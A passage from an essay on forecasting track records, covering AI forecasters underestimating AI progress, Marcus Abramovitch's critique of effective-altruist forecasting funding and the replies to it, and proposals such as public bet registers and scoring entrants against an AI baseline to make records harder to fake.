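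AI progress is a partial exception. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters both keep underestimating it. In early summer they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026, and it had solved two by the end of November. Anyone who forecast AI progress well this year probably didn't copy an AI forecaster. The institute also found about a year ago that AI systems were much worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if general AI arrived by 2030. They have probably improved since, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

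### Standing without usefulness

In April 2026 Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether good forecasting records are worth much, even when genuine. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and made tens of thousands of dollars on the prediction market Polymarket, so he stood to gain if people valued such records more. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, he estimated that effective altruists had put nearly $100 million into forecasting. He could point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and about 200,000 lives saved by a malaria charity, but to hardly any important decision that forecasts had clearly improved. He thinks the funding continues because forecasting has become part of the movement's culture. In his view, it is fun, lets people be right when others are wrong, and feels like work.

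The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its research had informed AI companies' safety policies and senior national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. In one public example, XPT participants expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did little to settle the argument about danger. These findings helped persuade Open Philanthropy to fund better benchmarks. The chief executive also conceded that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI, and that it would be much more useful to identify people whose forecasts deserve trust.

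A member of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting to organisations, agreed that platforms and research had received too much money. But he argued that forecasting improves decisions when advisers work directly with the people making them, and said his organisation was advising a British minister's team. A researcher at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, himself a superforecaster, thought the main benefit came from the process, which makes people ask precise questions and discuss their disagreements openly. He knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 63% than on one of 65%.

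Abramovitch seems right that there is little public evidence that forecasting improves decisions. The confidential examples may be real, but outsiders can't check them, and the people offering them earn their living from forecasting. His complaint is weaker against work on AI because, as several people replying to him point out, forecasts of when general AI will arrive already influence careers and grants. It is hard to show whether those forecasts led to better choices, because nobody knows what people would have done without them.

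A forecaster's record has little influence on people who trust it only when they like the answer, and even forecasting enthusiasts can do this. Alexander asked two AI services about the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI down, a cause his own movement was spending heavily on. Their estimates were 1% and 2.2%. He admitted to an "uh oh" moment, then decided that the question was probably not the kind such systems are good at. He may be right, and a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe could still be worth a lot of money.

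If a community admires forecasters for their rank alone, someone can earn a reputation for good judgement by forecasting basketball and elections, and then use it to get people to listen to their views on extinction risk.

### Making records harder to fake

The simplest protection against selective display is a public register. Bettors would enter every bet when they make it, with its terms and deadline, and losses and offers that nobody took would stay on the register. The movement with 32 coin-tossers would then have to show 80 wins out of 160. Kelly's offer to host Marcus's challenge would have been a step towards this, since his site already displayed a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

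A good result is also more convincing when someone singled out the forecaster before the test. Of the 527 entries on ForecastBench, about 90 may have been roughly as good as the market price. By chance alone, about two of those should have appeared significantly better than the market, and two did, the superforecasters and Cassi's system. These results would mean little by themselves, but other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the test, which makes luck a less convincing explanation.

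For tournaments, Sempere and Lawsen suggest making everyone answer every question, or assigning entrants the crowd's median forecast until they enter their own. Either method stops people from improving their average by choosing easy questions. Organisers could also record a cheap AI service's forecast on the day each entrant's forecast arrives, and give credit only for doing better, so that copying the service earns nothing. Suppose the service gives a probability of 20%, an entrant gives 10%, and the event doesn't happen. Her Brier score is 0.01 and the service's is 0.04, so she gets credit for the 0.03 improvement.

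Bets need judges who have no stake in the result and whom both sides choose before they know who is likely to win. Bryan Caplan and Daniel Litt agreed to judge their own bets on AI. Both seem to have deserved their opponents' trust, but later readers of the record have to trust that they were fair.

The stake also has to be large enough that someone who doesn't believe the claim would expect to lose more than the attention is worth to them. Even a large stake won't deter everyone, since Srinivasan's bet shows that some people will pay $1.5 million for attention.

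With people that rich, reducing the reward may be easier than raising the stake. Sempere and Lawsen propose keeping tournament winners anonymous. Bettors could do something similar by filing their bets with a registrar who keeps the names secret until the bets end and then publishes them all. A person who mainly wants attention now would have little reason to take part, but so would a sincere campaigner like Colbourn, who bets to warn other people in time.
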